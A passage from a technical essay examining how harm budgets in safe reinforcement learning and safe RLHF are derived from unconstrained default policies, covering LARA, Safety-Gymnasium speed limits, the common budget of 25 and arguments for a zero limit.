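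Labels can also replace the budget. *BSO* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) subtracts a penalty from the helpfulness of every unsafe response. If the penalty is large enough, the best policy gives almost no unsafe responses. Very large penalties make training unstable, so the method edits the preference data instead. If annotators preferred an unsafe response to a safe one, it swaps the preference, and if both responses are unsafe, it drops the pair. The permitted amount of harm is then zero for any starting model, although what counts as zero still depends on the quality of the labels.

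### A limit of −4 for Llama and 0.8 for Qwen

*Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (LARA) sets absolute limits without such labels. It uses a budget of −4 for a Llama model and 0.8 for a Qwen model, both with about 3 billion parameters. According to the paper, the Llama reference model already had a low expected cost, so a stricter limit was appropriate, while the Qwen model needed a more permissive one. The limits therefore depend on the reference models, but the paper gives no formula that connects them.

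The cost model was trained only on comparisons, so its zero is arbitrary. The paper doesn't say whether one cost model scored both language models. If each had its own, the two scales could have different zeros, and a limit of −4 might be no stricter than a limit of 0.8. In that case, we could compare the rule used for the two models but not the numbers, and even the claim that Llama started out less harmful would need other evidence.

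If a single cost model did score both, a gap of 4.8 units would mean that people should judge a response at the Qwen limit more harmful than a response to the same prompt at the Llama limit about 99% of the time. The Qwen model, which started out more harmful, would be allowed to remain much more harmful than the Llama model.

A sweep of budgets for the Llama model, with 20 candidate responses per prompt, shows how the model's limit relates to its default behavior.

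| Cost budget | Multiplier λ | Average cost reached |
|---|---|---|
| −2.00 | 0 | −3.503 |
| −3.00 | 0 | −3.503 |
| −3.50 | 0.066 | −3.641 |
| −3.75 | 0.266 | −3.887 |
| −4.00 | 0.605 | −4.131 |
| −4.25 | 1.662 | −4.376 |
| −4.50 | 17.373 | −4.519 |
| −5.00 | none | infeasible |

With λ at 0, LARA picks the most helpful response regardless of cost. The resulting average cost of −3.503 is therefore C_u, the cost of a helpfulness-only policy, and not C_ref, the reference model's cost, which the paper uses to justify the budget. Budgets of −2 and −3 have no effect because the helpfulness-only policy already meets them. A budget of −5 is impossible because even always choosing the least harmful of the 20 responses gives an average cost above −5.

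The useful range is only about one unit wide. When λ is above 17, cost decides almost every choice, so C_min is probably just below −4.52. The chosen budget of −4 is then roughly halfway between C_min and C_u, which is about what the range rule would give with α = 1/2. The paper doesn't mention such a rule, and the match may be a coincidence.

As with the drone, λ rises steeply as the budget approaches C_min. Tightening the budget from −4 to −4.25 nearly triples λ, and tightening it further to −4.5 multiplies λ by ten.

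In most rows the average cost is about 0.13 below the budget, probably because LARA estimates λ cautiously. It recomputes λ on 10,000 random resamples of its 2,000 calibration prompts and takes a value near the top of the results. This can also explain why the budget of −3.5 has a small positive multiplier even though the default of −3.503 just meets it.

A separate test shows that the sign of these scores is not a reliable guide to safety. The researchers scored the helpfulness-only policy with a public cost model from the Safe RLHF project, trained on safe and unsafe labels. By that measure the policy's responses were "highly harmful", yet its average on the comparison-only scale was −3.503. Treating 0 as the safety threshold on both scales would therefore class the policy as unsafe on the first and safe on the second.

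### Does training for helpfulness make a model more harmful?

Ignoring cost makes a running robot more dangerous, but it doesn't always make a language model more harmful. We can see why from the formula for the helpfulness-only policy. Let t = 1/β measure how strongly training favours helpfulness, so that t = 0 gives the reference model. As t increases, the expected cost changes at the rate

dJ_C/dt = E_x[ Cov(r, c | x) ],

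the average covariance between helpfulness and cost among responses to the same prompt. If more helpful responses tend to be more harmful, training for helpfulness raises the cost. If harmful responses tend to be unhelpful, it lowers the cost.

C_u can realistically be above or below C_ref, depending on the mix of prompts. Dai and colleagues give the example of a user who asks how to become a serial killer. A detailed plan would be more helpful than a refusal, but also more harmful. If a user asks for help with a spreadsheet, however, an insulting answer is both harmful and useless, so helpfulness training should make such answers rarer. Adding more prompts from people trying to provoke the model will probably raise C_u relative to C_ref.

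The limit also depends on which judge rates the responses. In LARA's experiments, GPT-4o-mini's helpfulness and harmlessness ratings had a correlation of 0.73 across methods and settings, compared with 0.13 for ratings from the Safe RLHF project's reward and cost models. LARA's researchers think GPT-4o-mini blends the two qualities into one general impression. When it judged the policies that choose among 20 responses, its harmlessness ratings hardly changed with λ. A developer relying on those ratings would have found little reason to constrain the helpfulness-only policy, which the Safe RLHF models rated as highly harmful.

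Wachi and colleagues ran into a similar problem. In early experiments, safety-trained models got higher helpfulness ratings than the researchers thought they deserved, so they used separate prompts for helpfulness and harmlessness. Anyone using C_u as a default has to check that it is higher than C_ref, with prompts and a judge that can tell helpfulness from harmlessness. If C_u is lower, a requirement to be no worse than the reference model has no effect.

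### Limiting how much a model gets worse

The limits described so far are meant to make a model safer than its reference. Developers also fine-tune models that have already had safety training, for instance to teach them a customer's task, and this can undo some of that training. Entesari and Fazlyab (2026), in *Beyond Average Safety*, limit how much safety the model may lose during fine-tuning.

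Their method uses a set of prompts with known safe responses. For each one it measures how much less likely the safe response has become:

Δ = log π_start(y | x) − log π_new(y | x).

A positive Δ means that the new model is less likely to give the safe response than the starting model was. The constraint allows Δ to exceed a threshold τ on at most a fraction α of the examples. With the main settings, τ = 0.1 and α = 0.05, at most 5% of the safe responses may lose more than about 10% of their original probability. Statisticians call this a chance constraint. It prevents large losses on many prompts, which a limit on the average could allow if small gains on other prompts offset them.

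A yes-or-no count gives no gradient to train on, so Entesari and Fazlyab replace it with a smooth upper bound. With these settings, the bound simplifies to requiring that the average of max(Δ, 0) stay below 0.005. This is much stricter than one would expect from the 5% rule and allows almost no deterioration.

They tested the method under harsh conditions. They gave three models additional safety training on 5,000 prompts with safe responses, then fine-tuned each on an ordinary task, with harmful examples making up half of the data. Afterwards, an automatic classifier checked the models' responses to 700 harmful prompts. The table gives the share it flagged as harmful when the ordinary task was grade-school mathematics.

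| Stage | Qwen-3.5-4B | Qwen-3.5-9B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| As released | 43.0% | 43.4% | 55.3% |
| After added safety training | 35.0% | 54.6% | 78.6% |
| After fine-tuning without protection | 63.7% | 68.1% | 89.4% |
| After fine-tuning with the chance constraint | 36.0% | 54.8% | 79.4% |

Each model trained with the constraint stayed within about one percentage point of its starting level of harmfulness, while those trained without it became much more harmful. But the smaller Qwen model solved fewer test problems with the constraint (26.7%) than without it (63.3%).

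But after fine-tuning with the same settings, one model gave harmful responses to about a third of the prompts and another to almost four fifths. The constraint limits how much fine-tuning changes a model, not how harmful the model already was. A customer told only that fine-tuning had preserved the model's safety would not know which of the two they had.

The table also shows that a limit depends heavily on which earlier model serves as the default. The additional safety training helped the smaller Qwen model but made the other two more harmful than the versions their developers had released. One possible reason is that fine-tuning on the new safe responses weakened refusals that the original developers had trained into the models. The protected Llama model was 0.8 percentage points worse than the checkpoint after safety training but 24.1 points worse than the released model, so a limit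 based on the released model would have rejected it.

Resetting the reference can also let small losses add up. If a developer fine-tunes a model ten times and uses the latest version as the reference each time, a safe response could lose 10% of its probability in every round without crossing the threshold, and end up with about 35% of its original probability. Keeping the original release as the reference for all ten rounds prevents this.

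If every new version has to beat the last one by a margin b, the budget falls by at least b each time and eventually drops below C_min. Safe RLHF avoids this problem because its limit is fixed at zero. Dai and colleagues' model already met this limit by the third round of training, so training mostly maintained its harmlessness and made it more helpful.

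## Does the permitted harm change when the optimizer changes?

It does whenever the limit is a fraction of the default cost. Suppose a new training algorithm multiplies the default cost C_u by some factor k. The budget d = αC_u grows by the same factor:

d_new = α · (k · C_u) = k · d_old.

A limit such as "half the default" puts no ceiling on the amount of harm. It sounds equally strict before and after the optimizer changes because the percentage reduction is 1 − α in both cases.

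In an invented example, a delivery robot earns reward for every parcel that arrives on time. With no limit on collisions, the first version has 10 per 1,000 trips. Its engineers then switch to a stronger optimizer, and the robot learns to save time by cutting across crowded pavements, which raises its unconstrained rate to 40. The 50% rule permits 5 collisions per 1,000 trips for the first version and 20 for the second. The engineers can truthfully report a 50% cut both times, yet the second robot may collide twice as often as the first did with no limit. The new limit exceeds the old unconstrained rate whenever k, the factor by which the unconstrained rate rises (here 4), is greater than 1/α, where α is the fraction of that rate the rule permits (here 0.5). If the second robot also makes twice as many trips a day, it is permitted eight times as many collisions per day as the first.

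The budget also changes with the optimizer under the other two rules. If 3 collisions per 1,000 trips are unavoidable, the range rule with α at one half gives budgets of 6.5 and 21.5. A margin rule that requires 5 fewer collisions than the default gives budgets of 5 and 35, so the budget rises by as much as the default does.

With an event limit on speed, the permitted harm can grow faster than the limit does. A robot's kinetic energy is proportional to the square of its speed, so an optimizer that doubles the top speed doubles the speed limit and quadruples the energy of a collision at that limit. Only natural ceilings, such as the length of an episode, cap what is permitted. A humanoid can't exceed its speed limit for more than 1,000 steps in a 1,000-step episode, so half its default can never be more than 500 steps.

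### When the default falls

The same formula tightens the limit when a new optimizer causes less harm. If the unconstrained harm C_u falls below C_min/α, the limit αC_u is less than the minimum achievable harm C_min and is impossible to meet. When α is one half, this happens once C_u is less than twice C_min.

Suppose a third optimizer brings the delivery robot's default down to 5 collisions per 1,000 trips. Half of that would be a limit of 2.5, but 3 collisions are unavoidable, perhaps because people sometimes walk into the robot. Training may then produce a robot that hardly delivers anything. So the optimizer with the best default gets a limit it can't meet, while the one with a default of 40 gets a limit of 20, which it can easily meet. The range rule avoids this by setting the limit at 4, above the unavoidable 3.

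### Does a stronger optimizer have a higher default cost?

The permitted harm often changes with the optimizer, but not reliably. Ji and colleagues compared two versions of PPO, MAPPO and HAPPO, on robots whose joints are divided among several controllers. HAPPO earned more reward on all eight robots. On the humanoid, it raised the default cost, measured in steps spent above the speed limit, from 159 to 430, so a budget of half the default would have risen from 79 to 215. The default also rose for the swimmer, the walker and one of two ants. It fell by 2% to 10% for the other ant, the hopper and both cheetahs. Three of those four robots were already speeding for about 950 or more of 1,000 steps, so their cost had little room to rise.

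Two optimizers can also earn the same reward but differ greatly in cost. OmniSafe, a software library for safe reinforcement learning, publishes results for four unconstrained algorithms in its *On-Policy Algorithms*. In one task, a simple robot has to reach a series of goals among hazards.

| Unconstrained algorithm | Reward | Default cost | Half the default |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy gradient | 26.19 | 201.22 | 100.6 |
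| Natural policy gradient | 26.92 | 57.92 | 29.0 |
| TRPO | 27.20 | 45.88 | 22.9 |
| PPO | 25.44 | 55.72 | 27.9 |

Policy gradient is the oldest and simplest of the four algorithms. It reaches about as many goals as the others but incurs about four times the cost, so a budget based on it would be about four times as loose. When a car-like robot performs the same task, all four defaults lie between 55 and 59, so the choice of algorithm hardly affects the budget.

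### Safety-Gymnasium's two sets of speed limits

Safety-Gymnasium published two sets of speed limits for the same six robots. If its designers used the 50% rule both times, the unconstrained top speeds changed in the same proportions as the limits.

| Robot | Limit in version 0 (m/s) | Limit in version 1 (m/s) | Ratio | Ratio of kinetic energy at the limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swimmer | 0.04845 | 0.2282 | 4.71 | 22.2 |
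| Hopper | 0.37315 | 0.7402 | 1.98 | 3.9 |
| Walker2d | 1.7075 | 2.3415 | 1.37 | 1.9 |
| HalfCheetah | 2.8795 | 3.2096 | 1.11 | 1.2 |
| Ant | 2.5745 | 2.6222 | 1.02 | 1.04 |
| Humanoid | 2.3475 | 1.4149 | 0.60 | 0.4 |

Between version 0 and version 1, five limits rose and one fell. A swimmer moving at 0.1 metres per second was at twice the old limit but is well within the new one. A humanoid moving at 2 metres per second was within the old limit but now exceeds the limit at every step.

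The documentation lists both sets without explaining the change. The release notes, as copied in Ecosyste.ms' *Recent Releases of safety-gymnasium*, record it in one line under version 0.2.0 and don't give a reason either. A change in the PPO code or its settings might explain it, but this is only a guess. OmniSafe compared three implementations of PPO on the swimmer, and their average rewards were 38, 113 and 274. The swimmer earns reward almost entirely for forward speed, so switching implementations could easily account for a limit 4.7 times as high, even if the robots and the rule stayed the same.

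### Half speed under a stronger algorithm

SAC (Soft Actor-Critic) and TD3 (Twin Delayed Deep Deterministic Policy Gradient) often learn faster than PPO because they reuse stored experience many times, whereas PPO discards its data after each round of updates. Nobody has published Safety-Gymnasium limits based on either, but we can estimate them for the cheetah.

In the standard cheetah task, the reward for each step is the forward speed in metres per second minus a small penalty for effort. Every episode lasts 1,000 steps, so dividing the total reward by 1,000 gives a lower bound on the average speed. The penalty can't exceed 0.6 per step as long as the commands to the six joints stay within their permitted range, so the bound is fairly tight for SAC and TD3. Results from constrained training are consistent with this. In Ji and colleagues' experiments, a cheetah that never broke the limit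 of 3.2096 metres per second earned a reward of 3,025, just below the maximum of 3,210 possible under that limit.

*Actor-Accelerated Policy Dual Averaging for Reinforcement Learning in Continuous Action Spaces* (2026) reports rewards for SAC and TD3 after a million steps, the usual length of the reference run. The table lists them alongside OmniSafe's results for PPO. OmniSafe doesn't state how long it trained the first three.

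| Unconstrained cheetah | Reward | Average speed, at least (m/s) | Half of that (m/s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, OmniSafe's code | 3,507 | 3.5 | 1.8 |
| PPO, Stable-Baselines3's code | 5,075 | 5.1 | 2.5 |
| PPO, Tianshou's code | 6,299 | 6.3 | 3.1 |
| PPO, ten million steps | 6,922 | 6.9 | 3.5 |
| TD3, one million steps | 10,228 | 10.2 | 5.1 |
| SAC, one million steps | 11,892 | 11.9 | 5.9 |

The 50% rule uses top speed, which is higher than average speed, so the last column understates the limits. Switching to SAC would raise the cheetah's limit from 3.2 to at least 5.9 metres per second, an increase of at least 85%. A collision at 5.9 metres per second has 3.4 times the energy of one at 3.2. The new limit would be 93% of the top speed that the present limit implies for PPO, so a cheetah trained with PPO could run at almost full speed and still count as safe.

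SAC gives the cheetah its loosest limit, but it would give the swimmer a tighter limit than TD3 would. On the swimmer, SAC's reward was only 43.5 and TD3's was 93.3, which correspond to average speeds of about 0.04 and 0.09 metres per second.

*Learning Realistic Athletic Sprinting Without Demonstrations* (2026) found a similar gap between algorithms in a simulated sprinter. Policies trained with TD3 and SAC covered around 100 metres in 10 seconds, while those trained with PPO covered around 60. Half the average speed is therefore about 5 metres per second for TD3 and SAC, and about 3 for PPO. All three algorithms had converged, and PPO had trained for three to four times as many hours, so more training would probably not have closed the gap.

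A team can also change the default a lot without changing the algorithm. *The Optimizer Is the Agent (2026)* describes a search over training settings that raised a cheetah robot's reward from 3,512 to 7,622. Much of the last improvement came from making the robot explore more at the start of training. A speed limit based on the tuned robot would be roughly twice as high as one based on the untuned robot.

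### Random seeds, training length and reward design

A random seed determines a robot's initial network and the chance events during training, so two runs that differ only in their seed can have different default costs. OmniSafe's unconstrained PPO hopper, for example, had an average cost of 550 with a standard deviation of 238. A budget of half the default cost would be 156 for a run one standard deviation below the average and 394 for a run one standard deviation above it. For the humanoid, which was speeding nearly all the time in every run, the standard deviation was only 7.

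In *CRAX*, Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues (2026) measured how many seeds a reliable estimate needs. CRAX is a collection of safety tasks that runs on graphics processors, which makes it practical to repeat long training runs. The researchers trained eight algorithms on eight tasks with 20 seeds each. The 95% confidence interval extended about 40% either side of the average with three seeds, and about 22% with five. If a team measured a default of 100 with three seeds, a budget of half the true default could plausibly be anywhere from 30 to 70. In two tasks, the first three runs happened to give similar results, so the interval was narrower than with all 20.

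Even ten seeds may be too few to average out chance. CRAX has three versions of a humanoid task that differ mainly in their speed limit, which doesn't affect how unconstrained PPO trains. PPO should therefore learn the same behaviour in all three and break the stricter limits more often. Instead, it broke the most lenient limit on an average of 1,153 steps out of 2,000, the middle one on 1,245 and the strictest on only 607. Its reward was also less than half as high in the strictest version. Chance is the most likely reason, and if so, it also produced the loosest half-default budgets, which are in the two easier versions.

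A limit based on a maximum is especially unstable. One lurch during a fall can set a robot's top speed, and recording more episodes can raise that figure but never lower it. The average speed over many steps, or the speed the robot exceeds 5% of the time, would vary less.

Training length matters because robots usually get faster as they learn. One copy of the Safety-Gymnasium documentation page gives the length of the reference runs as ten million steps, and another gives it as one million. The current limits imply top speeds in those runs of 6.4 metres per second for the cheetah and 2.8 for the humanoid. But after ten million steps, OmniSafe's PPO robots earned rewards that correspond to average speeds of at least 6.9 and 3.3. The humanoid figure allows for the 5 points it earns per step for staying upright. An average can't exceed a maximum, so one million is probably the correct length.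 With runs ten times as long, the limits would have been at least 8% higher for the cheetah and 16% higher for the humanoid.

The reward function affects the default even more directly. Suppose a robot earns v − wv² per step, where v is its speed and w is the weight on energy use. Its best speed is 1/(2w). With w at 0.1, the robot runs at 5 metres per second, and a limit set at half that speed is 2.5. If the designer decides energy use matters less and lowers w to 0.05, the best speed becomes 10 and the limit rises to 5, even though nobody has reconsidered what speed is safe.

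Designers also often build safety penalties into the reward itself. Tomilin and colleagues trained a version of PPO that subtracts cost from reward. On the most lenient humanoid task, its average cost was 1.0, compared with 1,153 for ordinary PPO. A limit set at half the default cost would therefore be 0.5 steps if the default came from the penalized version and 577 if it came from ordinary PPO. A rule based on "the unconstrained policy" has to specify which penalties the reward may contain.

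### Inflating the baseline

Anyone who benefits from a loose limit has a reason to report a high default harm. Each additional unit reported raises the limit by α units. If the reported default is more than 1/α times the true default, the limit has no effect.

For OmniSafe's goal-reaching robot, a developer who plans to use TRPO could measure the default with policy gradient instead and get a budget of 100.6. Unconstrained TRPO already meets this budget with a cost of 45.88, so the developer could advertise a 50% reduction without doing any safety training. The developer could also raise the baseline by reporting the worst of several seeds, removing safety penalties from the reward, or testing the robot in unusually crowded surroundings. Each of these also has an innocent use, so deliberate inflation is hard to prove.

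Researchers who compare algorithms have little to gain from inflating the baseline, since every algorithm faces the same limit. The incentive is stronger when money depends on the baseline, as with forest carbon credits. A conservation project forecasts how much forest would be lost without it, then sells credits for the difference between the forecast and the actual loss. In *Action needed to make carbon offsets from forest conservation work for climate change mitigation*, West, Wunder and colleagues (2023) checked the forecasts of 26 projects in six countries by comparing each project with a weighted combination of similar forests that had no project. Most projects had not significantly reduced deforestation, and only about 6% of the 89 million credits examined corresponded to real reductions in emissions.

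Deliberate exaggeration may not explain all of that gap. Many forecasts assumed that past deforestation rates would continue, but those rates can fall for reasons unrelated to a project. A baseline for an AI system is easier to check because an outsider can repeat a training run, while nobody can observe the same forest without the project. Repeating the run requires the developer to disclose the code, settings, seeds and test conditions, and the outsider to have enough computing power.

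### Freezing the reference run

The usual response to these problems is to measure the default once and keep the resulting number. Later changes to the algorithm, seed or training length then don't move the limit, and inflating a new baseline doesn't loosen it. If the delivery company fixes its limit at 5 collisions per 1,000 trips, the stronger optimizer has to reduce collisions from 40 to 5, or by 87.5%. For a cheetah trained with SAC, the present limit of 3.2 metres per second is at most 27% of its unconstrained top speed.

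CRAX already takes its most lenient speed limits from version 1 of Safety-Gymnasium, rounded to two decimals, instead of recalculating them for its own training runs of 500 million steps. Tomilin and colleagues also use a fixed cost budget of 25 throughout, so whether the budget constrains an optimizer depends on the cost that optimizer incurs, as it should with a safety limit. For example, in one task a humanoid has to move forward under a low ceiling. Unconstrained PPO has an average cost of 20.2, so the budget doesn't constrain it, but unconstrained SAC exceeds 25, so the same budget does constrain SAC.

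A frozen limit may have no effect on a weak optimizer. In *Off-Policy Safe Reinforcement Learning with Constrained Optimistic Exploration* (2026), none of the humanoids trained with the comparison algorithms walked fast enough to break the speed limit, and their safety costs stayed near zero. This is inconvenient for a benchmark but harmless if the aim is to limit speed.

Freezing a cost budget works for only one task at a time. Li and colleagues tried a budget of 20 on every task instead of adjusting it to each task's difficulty. Rewards for pushing a box and pressing buttons fell to near zero with every algorithm, so these tasks could no longer show which algorithm was better. PPO with a multiplier, for example, scored only 1.81 for pushing and 2.62 for pressing buttons. Rewards for the running robots stayed high.

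Freezing a limit also preserves any accidents in how it was set. If Safety-Gymnasium had frozen its version 0 limits, the hopper's would be half what it is now and the humanoid's 66% higher. If it had used SAC, the cheetah's would be nearly twice as high. Freezing prevents a limit from drifting but gives no reason to prefer one of these starting points to another. CRAX's strictest limit for the hopper, 0.37 metres per second, is half its most lenient one and matches, to two decimals, the limit for every hopper in Safety-Gymnasium's version 0.

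## Does a default-based threshold say what harm is acceptable?

Not by itself, and most researchers who use one don't claim that it does. The same number can be any of three things:

- a test setting, which makes a task hard enough to compare algorithms;
- an engineering target, which tells developers what result to aim for;
- a statement of acceptable harm, which records a judgment that this much harm is tolerable.

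A limit set at a fraction of the harm an unconstrained policy causes usually works for a test, where it only has to be achievable and strict enough to change the policy's behavior. To call that much harm acceptable, one needs a reason that mentions the people or property at risk, and "half of what the unconstrained policy does" describes only the optimizer.

### What researchers say their thresholds mean

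The wording in most papers is consistent with treating the threshold as a test setting. Markowitz and colleagues chose half the default because it required safer behavior without making the task impossible. *OmniPiano* (2026), a benchmark in which robot hands play the piano, trains two algorithms, CPO and CUP, on a task that limits the power used by the hands' motors, with cost budgets of 4.32, 14.4, 43.2 and 144. CPO played less accurately under the two strictest budgets, while CUP was least accurate under the loosest. Neither got its average cost down to 4.32. The experiment measures how sensitive the algorithms are to the budget, which doesn't require deciding which of the four budgets is acceptable.

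Ray, Achiam and Amodei describe the threshold in two ways in *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, the paper that introduced Safety Gym. They define it as "a human-selected hyperparameter", the usual term for a setting that researchers fix before training, such as the size of a neural network. Safety Gym supplies costs but no thresholds, because they think the human designer should choose the threshold. But they also argue that safety requirements generally have a point beyond which lowering the cost no longer makes a system meaningfully safer, and that the threshold corresponds to this point. This second description is a claim about harm, and they don't try to show that the threshold in their own experiments sits at such a point.

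Ma, Ji and Gao (2024), in *Adversarial Constrained Policy Optimization*, treat the budget of 25 as a target and judge a result better the closer its cost is to 25, whether above or below. In a task where a car-like robot drives to a series of goals, their algorithm earned a reward of 26.50 at a cost of 26.90, while PPO with a multiplier earned 20.68 at a cost of 21.02. They rank their own result first on both reward and cost. Ray and colleagues rank any policy that breaks the budget below any policy that keeps it. Applied strictly, their rule would put PPO first, because it was the only one of the five algorithms with a cost under 25.

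In another task, a robot has to circle without leaving a safe area. CPO's cost of 12.88 counts as better than the 1.12 of the paper's own algorithm because it is closer to the limit of 25. This makes sense as engineering, since a cost below the limit often means that the robot could have earned more reward, and CPO did earn more (32.69 against 27.08). But if 25 were the most harm considered acceptable, there would be no reason to rate a robot lower for causing less.

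Ma and colleagues also point out that costs and budgets can have a clear physical meaning, which makes them easier to set than the weights in a reward function. But an engineer can know exactly what 25 steps above a speed limit means without knowing whether 25 is too many.

In CRAX, Tomilin and colleagues come closest to using the language of acceptable harm. They call a policy safe when its cost stays below 25, so unconstrained PPO counts as safe in two of the eight tasks at the easiest level. In one of those tasks, it ranks first because it has the highest reward of any safe policy. This makes sense if "safe" means "within the budget", but it will mislead readers who take the word in its ordinary sense.

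### How 25 became the usual budget

The budget of 25 goes back to OpenAI's *Safety Gym* (2019). Ray and colleagues list it among their training settings and give no reason for it. Their episodes last 1,000 steps, so this budget lets the robot do something unsafe in 2.5% of the steps.

Ji and colleagues adopted the number for Safety-Gymnasium in 2023 and reported every cost as a multiple of it. Those multiples show that the budget has little to do with any particular task. It permits about three quarters of the default cost when the four-legged robot pushes a box, but only 3% when the same robot runs in a circle. Ji and colleagues caution that results from their simulations may not carry over to complex safety-critical applications.

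Papers from 2026 still use a budget of 25. *Reachability-Aware Diffusion Policy Optimization* applies it to ten Safety-Gymnasium tasks, six with speed limits and four with navigation. *Stochastic Decision Horizons for Survival-Based Constrained Reinforcement Learning* calls 25 the benchmark's "native cost limit", although Ray and colleagues deliberately left the threshold out of the tasks they designed.

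A limit of 25 also no longer means what it did originally. The humanoid episodes in CRAX last 2,000 steps, so 25 unsafe steps are 1.25% of an episode, compared with 2.5% of a 1,000-step episode. The units of cost also differ between tasks. In one CRAX task, cost accrues whenever a six-legged robot puts a restricted foot on the floor. In another, it grows with the square of how far a walking robot's foot lands inside a hazard.

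*Stochastic Decision Horizons* converts the budget into a per-step limit by multiplying it by 1 minus the discount factor γ. Ray and colleagues had divided the budget by the episode length and got 0.025. The two methods agree if γ is 0.999. With the more common value of 0.99, the converted limit would be 0.25, which is ten times as lenient.

Teams still have a good reason to reuse the number. If each team picks its own budget, nobody can tell whether a better score comes from a better algorithm or a looser limit. Any shared budget solves that problem. But the number may be unsuitable when someone uses it for a purpose that depends on its value, as Coursey and colleagues did with their coffee mug.

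### The case for a limit of zero

Wagner, Kanwar and Ong (2025), in *SB-TRPO*, object to all positive budgets. They argue that in many safety-critical settings, any cost above zero represents a catastrophe, such as a robot hitting a person, so it makes no sense to ask how many are acceptable per episode. A positive budget permits some anyway, so the algorithm solves a different problem from the one its designers care about.

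They also argue that positive budgets "conflate the problem specification with an algorithmic hyperparameter". A specification defines what the system must do and shouldn't change because training is going badly, whereas a hyperparameter is something researchers adjust until training goes well. The cost budget, d, is used as both. If a robot is learning too slowly, its team can raise d, and the robot will probably learn faster, but the team will also be permitting more harm. Someone who reads only the final result can't tell whether d was set to limit harm or to help training.

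Unlike a default-based threshold, a limit of zero means the same thing in every task and doesn't change with the optimizer. It also prevents clean episodes from compensating for a bad one, which other limits on average cost allow. Costs can't be negative, so their average can be zero only if practically every episode has a cost of zero.

Wagner and colleagues trained four existing algorithms with limits of 0 and 15 to see what a positive limit does. TRPO-Lagrangian and RCPO learn a multiplier, while CPO and C-TRPO are designed to keep every update within the limit. The first table gives the safety probability, the share of episodes without a violation.

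| Safety probability, limit 0 → limit 15 | Car Circle | Swimmer Velocity | Point Push | Point Goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 81% → 44% | 33% → 0% | 78% → 64% | 79% → 82% |
| CPO | 99% → 54% | 99% → 0.1% | 77% → 61% | 86% → 69% |
| RCPO | 90% → 61% | 67% → 0% | 84% → 60% | 85% → 71% |
| C-TRPO | 97% → 69% | 97% → 0.9% | 83% → 58% | 88% → 66% |

Safety fell in 15 of the 16 comparisons, and episodes without a violation almost disappeared for the swimmer. Part of the drop follows from how safety is measured, since a swimmer that breaks the speed limit for 15 steps in every episode meets its budget exactly but has a safety probability of zero. This still supports the objection, because it shows that an algorithm allowed to cause harm tends to do so.

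The second table gives the safe reward, which is the average reward when every episode with a violation counts as zero.

| Safe reward, limit 0 → limit 15 | Car Circle | Swimmer Velocity | Point Push | Point Goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 11 → 6.8 | 1.3 → 0.0 | −0.49 → 0.29 | 0.09 → −0.18 |
| CPO | 0.96 → 8.3 | −3.8 → 0.0014 | −1.2 → 0.24 | −1.3 → 0.29 |
| RCPO | 10 → 9.4 | 7.0 → 0.0 | −0.48 → 0.43 | −0.012 → 1.0 |
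| C-TRPO | 0.54 → 11 | −18 → 0.05 | −1.4 → 0.48 | −2.2 → 1.2 |

Wagner and colleagues conclude that on the easier tasks, which include Car Circle and the speed-limit tasks, the algorithms became much less safe without substantially improving their rewards. On Car Circle, this is true of TRPO-Lagrangian and RCPO, which lost safe reward, but not of CPO and C-TRPO, which gained a great deal. With a limit of zero, CPO and C-TRPO had moved back and forth near the middle of the circle and earned almost nothing.

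Safe reward can't show whether the swimmer gained anything from the looser limit, because a swimmer that moves fast but breaks the limit once per episode scores zero, however much reward it earns. On the two harder tasks, seven of the eight safe rewards went from negative to positive, so the looser limit did allow some progress there. The evidence that algorithms use up a positive allowance is therefore much stronger than the evidence that they gain nothing from it.

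### What a limit of zero leaves open

Wagner and colleagues accept that some harms aren't catastrophes, and give the example of a robot that has to finish its mission before its battery runs out. Often a robot can avoid all wear, delay or energy use only by staying switched off. Tomilin and colleagues similarly distinguish applications with no margin for error, such as nuclear reactors, from those where perfect safety is sometimes unattainable and the aim is to reduce unsafe behavior. Their example of the second kind is a self-driving car, which has to deal with unpredictable pedestrians and imperfect sensors.

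A budget of zero also doesn't determine the event limit. For the hopper and the swimmer, Wagner and colleagues used Safety-Gymnasium's speed limits, which come from unconstrained PPO runs. The definition of a violation therefore still depends on an optimizer's default behavior, even though the budget no longer does.

Another question is what to do when training can't reach zero cost. Wagner and colleagues compared their own algorithm, SB-TRPO, with ten others, all aiming for zero cost. SB-TRPO came close on the easier tasks, with safety probabilities of 99% for Car Circle, 98% for the swimmer and 100% for the hopper, but not on the harder ones.

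| Task | SB-TRPO: safety probability | SB-TRPO: safe reward | Highest safety probability of any algorithm | Safe reward of that algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Point Push | 79% | 0.33 | 84% (RCPO) | −0.48 |
| Car Push | 71% | 0.38 | 93% (CPO) | −1.3 |
| Point Goal | 68% | 1.6 | 88% (C-TRPO) | −2.2 |
| Car Goal | 66% | 1.4 | 89% (C-TRPO) | −1.9 |

No algorithm came near completing 100% of its episodes safely, and on all four tasks the safest algorithm had a negative safe reward. Wagner and colleagues recommend adding safeguards when such a system is deployed. Even with a training limit of zero, someone would still have to decide before deployment how much harm is acceptable, by judging whether a robot that completes 68% of its episodes safely, plus whatever the safeguards catch, is good enough.

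The average cost would be a poor guide to that decision. SB-TRPO's average on Point Goal was 18, which would count as safe under a budget of 25, but 68% of episodes had no cost, so the rest must have averaged about 56. In *Revisiting Safe Exploration in Safe Reinforcement learning*, Eckel, Zhang and Bödecker (2024) criticize limits on expected cost because they treat rare severe events as equal to frequent mild ones. They propose also measuring the longest unbroken run of unsafe steps. A robot that brushes a hazard 25 separate times, for one step each, has the same cost as one that stays in it for 25 steps, but the second has a much longer run.

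Very strict limits can also stop a robot from learning its task. In *Safety Representations for Safer Policy Learning* (2025), a limit of 0 led to very few failures on several tasks, including robot walking and turning a pen with a robotic hand, but the policies learned nothing about the task. The experiments instead used 0.1 because training worked at that limit, a practice that Wagner and colleagues criticize. If each failure counts as 1 toward the limit and ends the episode, 0.1 permits one failure in ten episodes.

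Multiplier methods have a particular problem when the limit is zero, because measured harm can never fall below the limit and so the multiplier can only go up. The robot may stay unsafe for a long time if the multiplier starts low, and it stays too cautious if the multiplier gets too high.

SB-TRPO uses no multiplier. Before each update, it calculates the largest cost reduction available in one small step. It then requires the update to achieve a fixed share of that reduction and tries to increase reward subject to that requirement. If the cost is 40 and one step could lower it to 36, a share of 75% requires a reduction of 3. In theory, for a problem with finitely many states and actions, any share below 100% eventually leads to the lowest possible cost and the best reward available at that cost.

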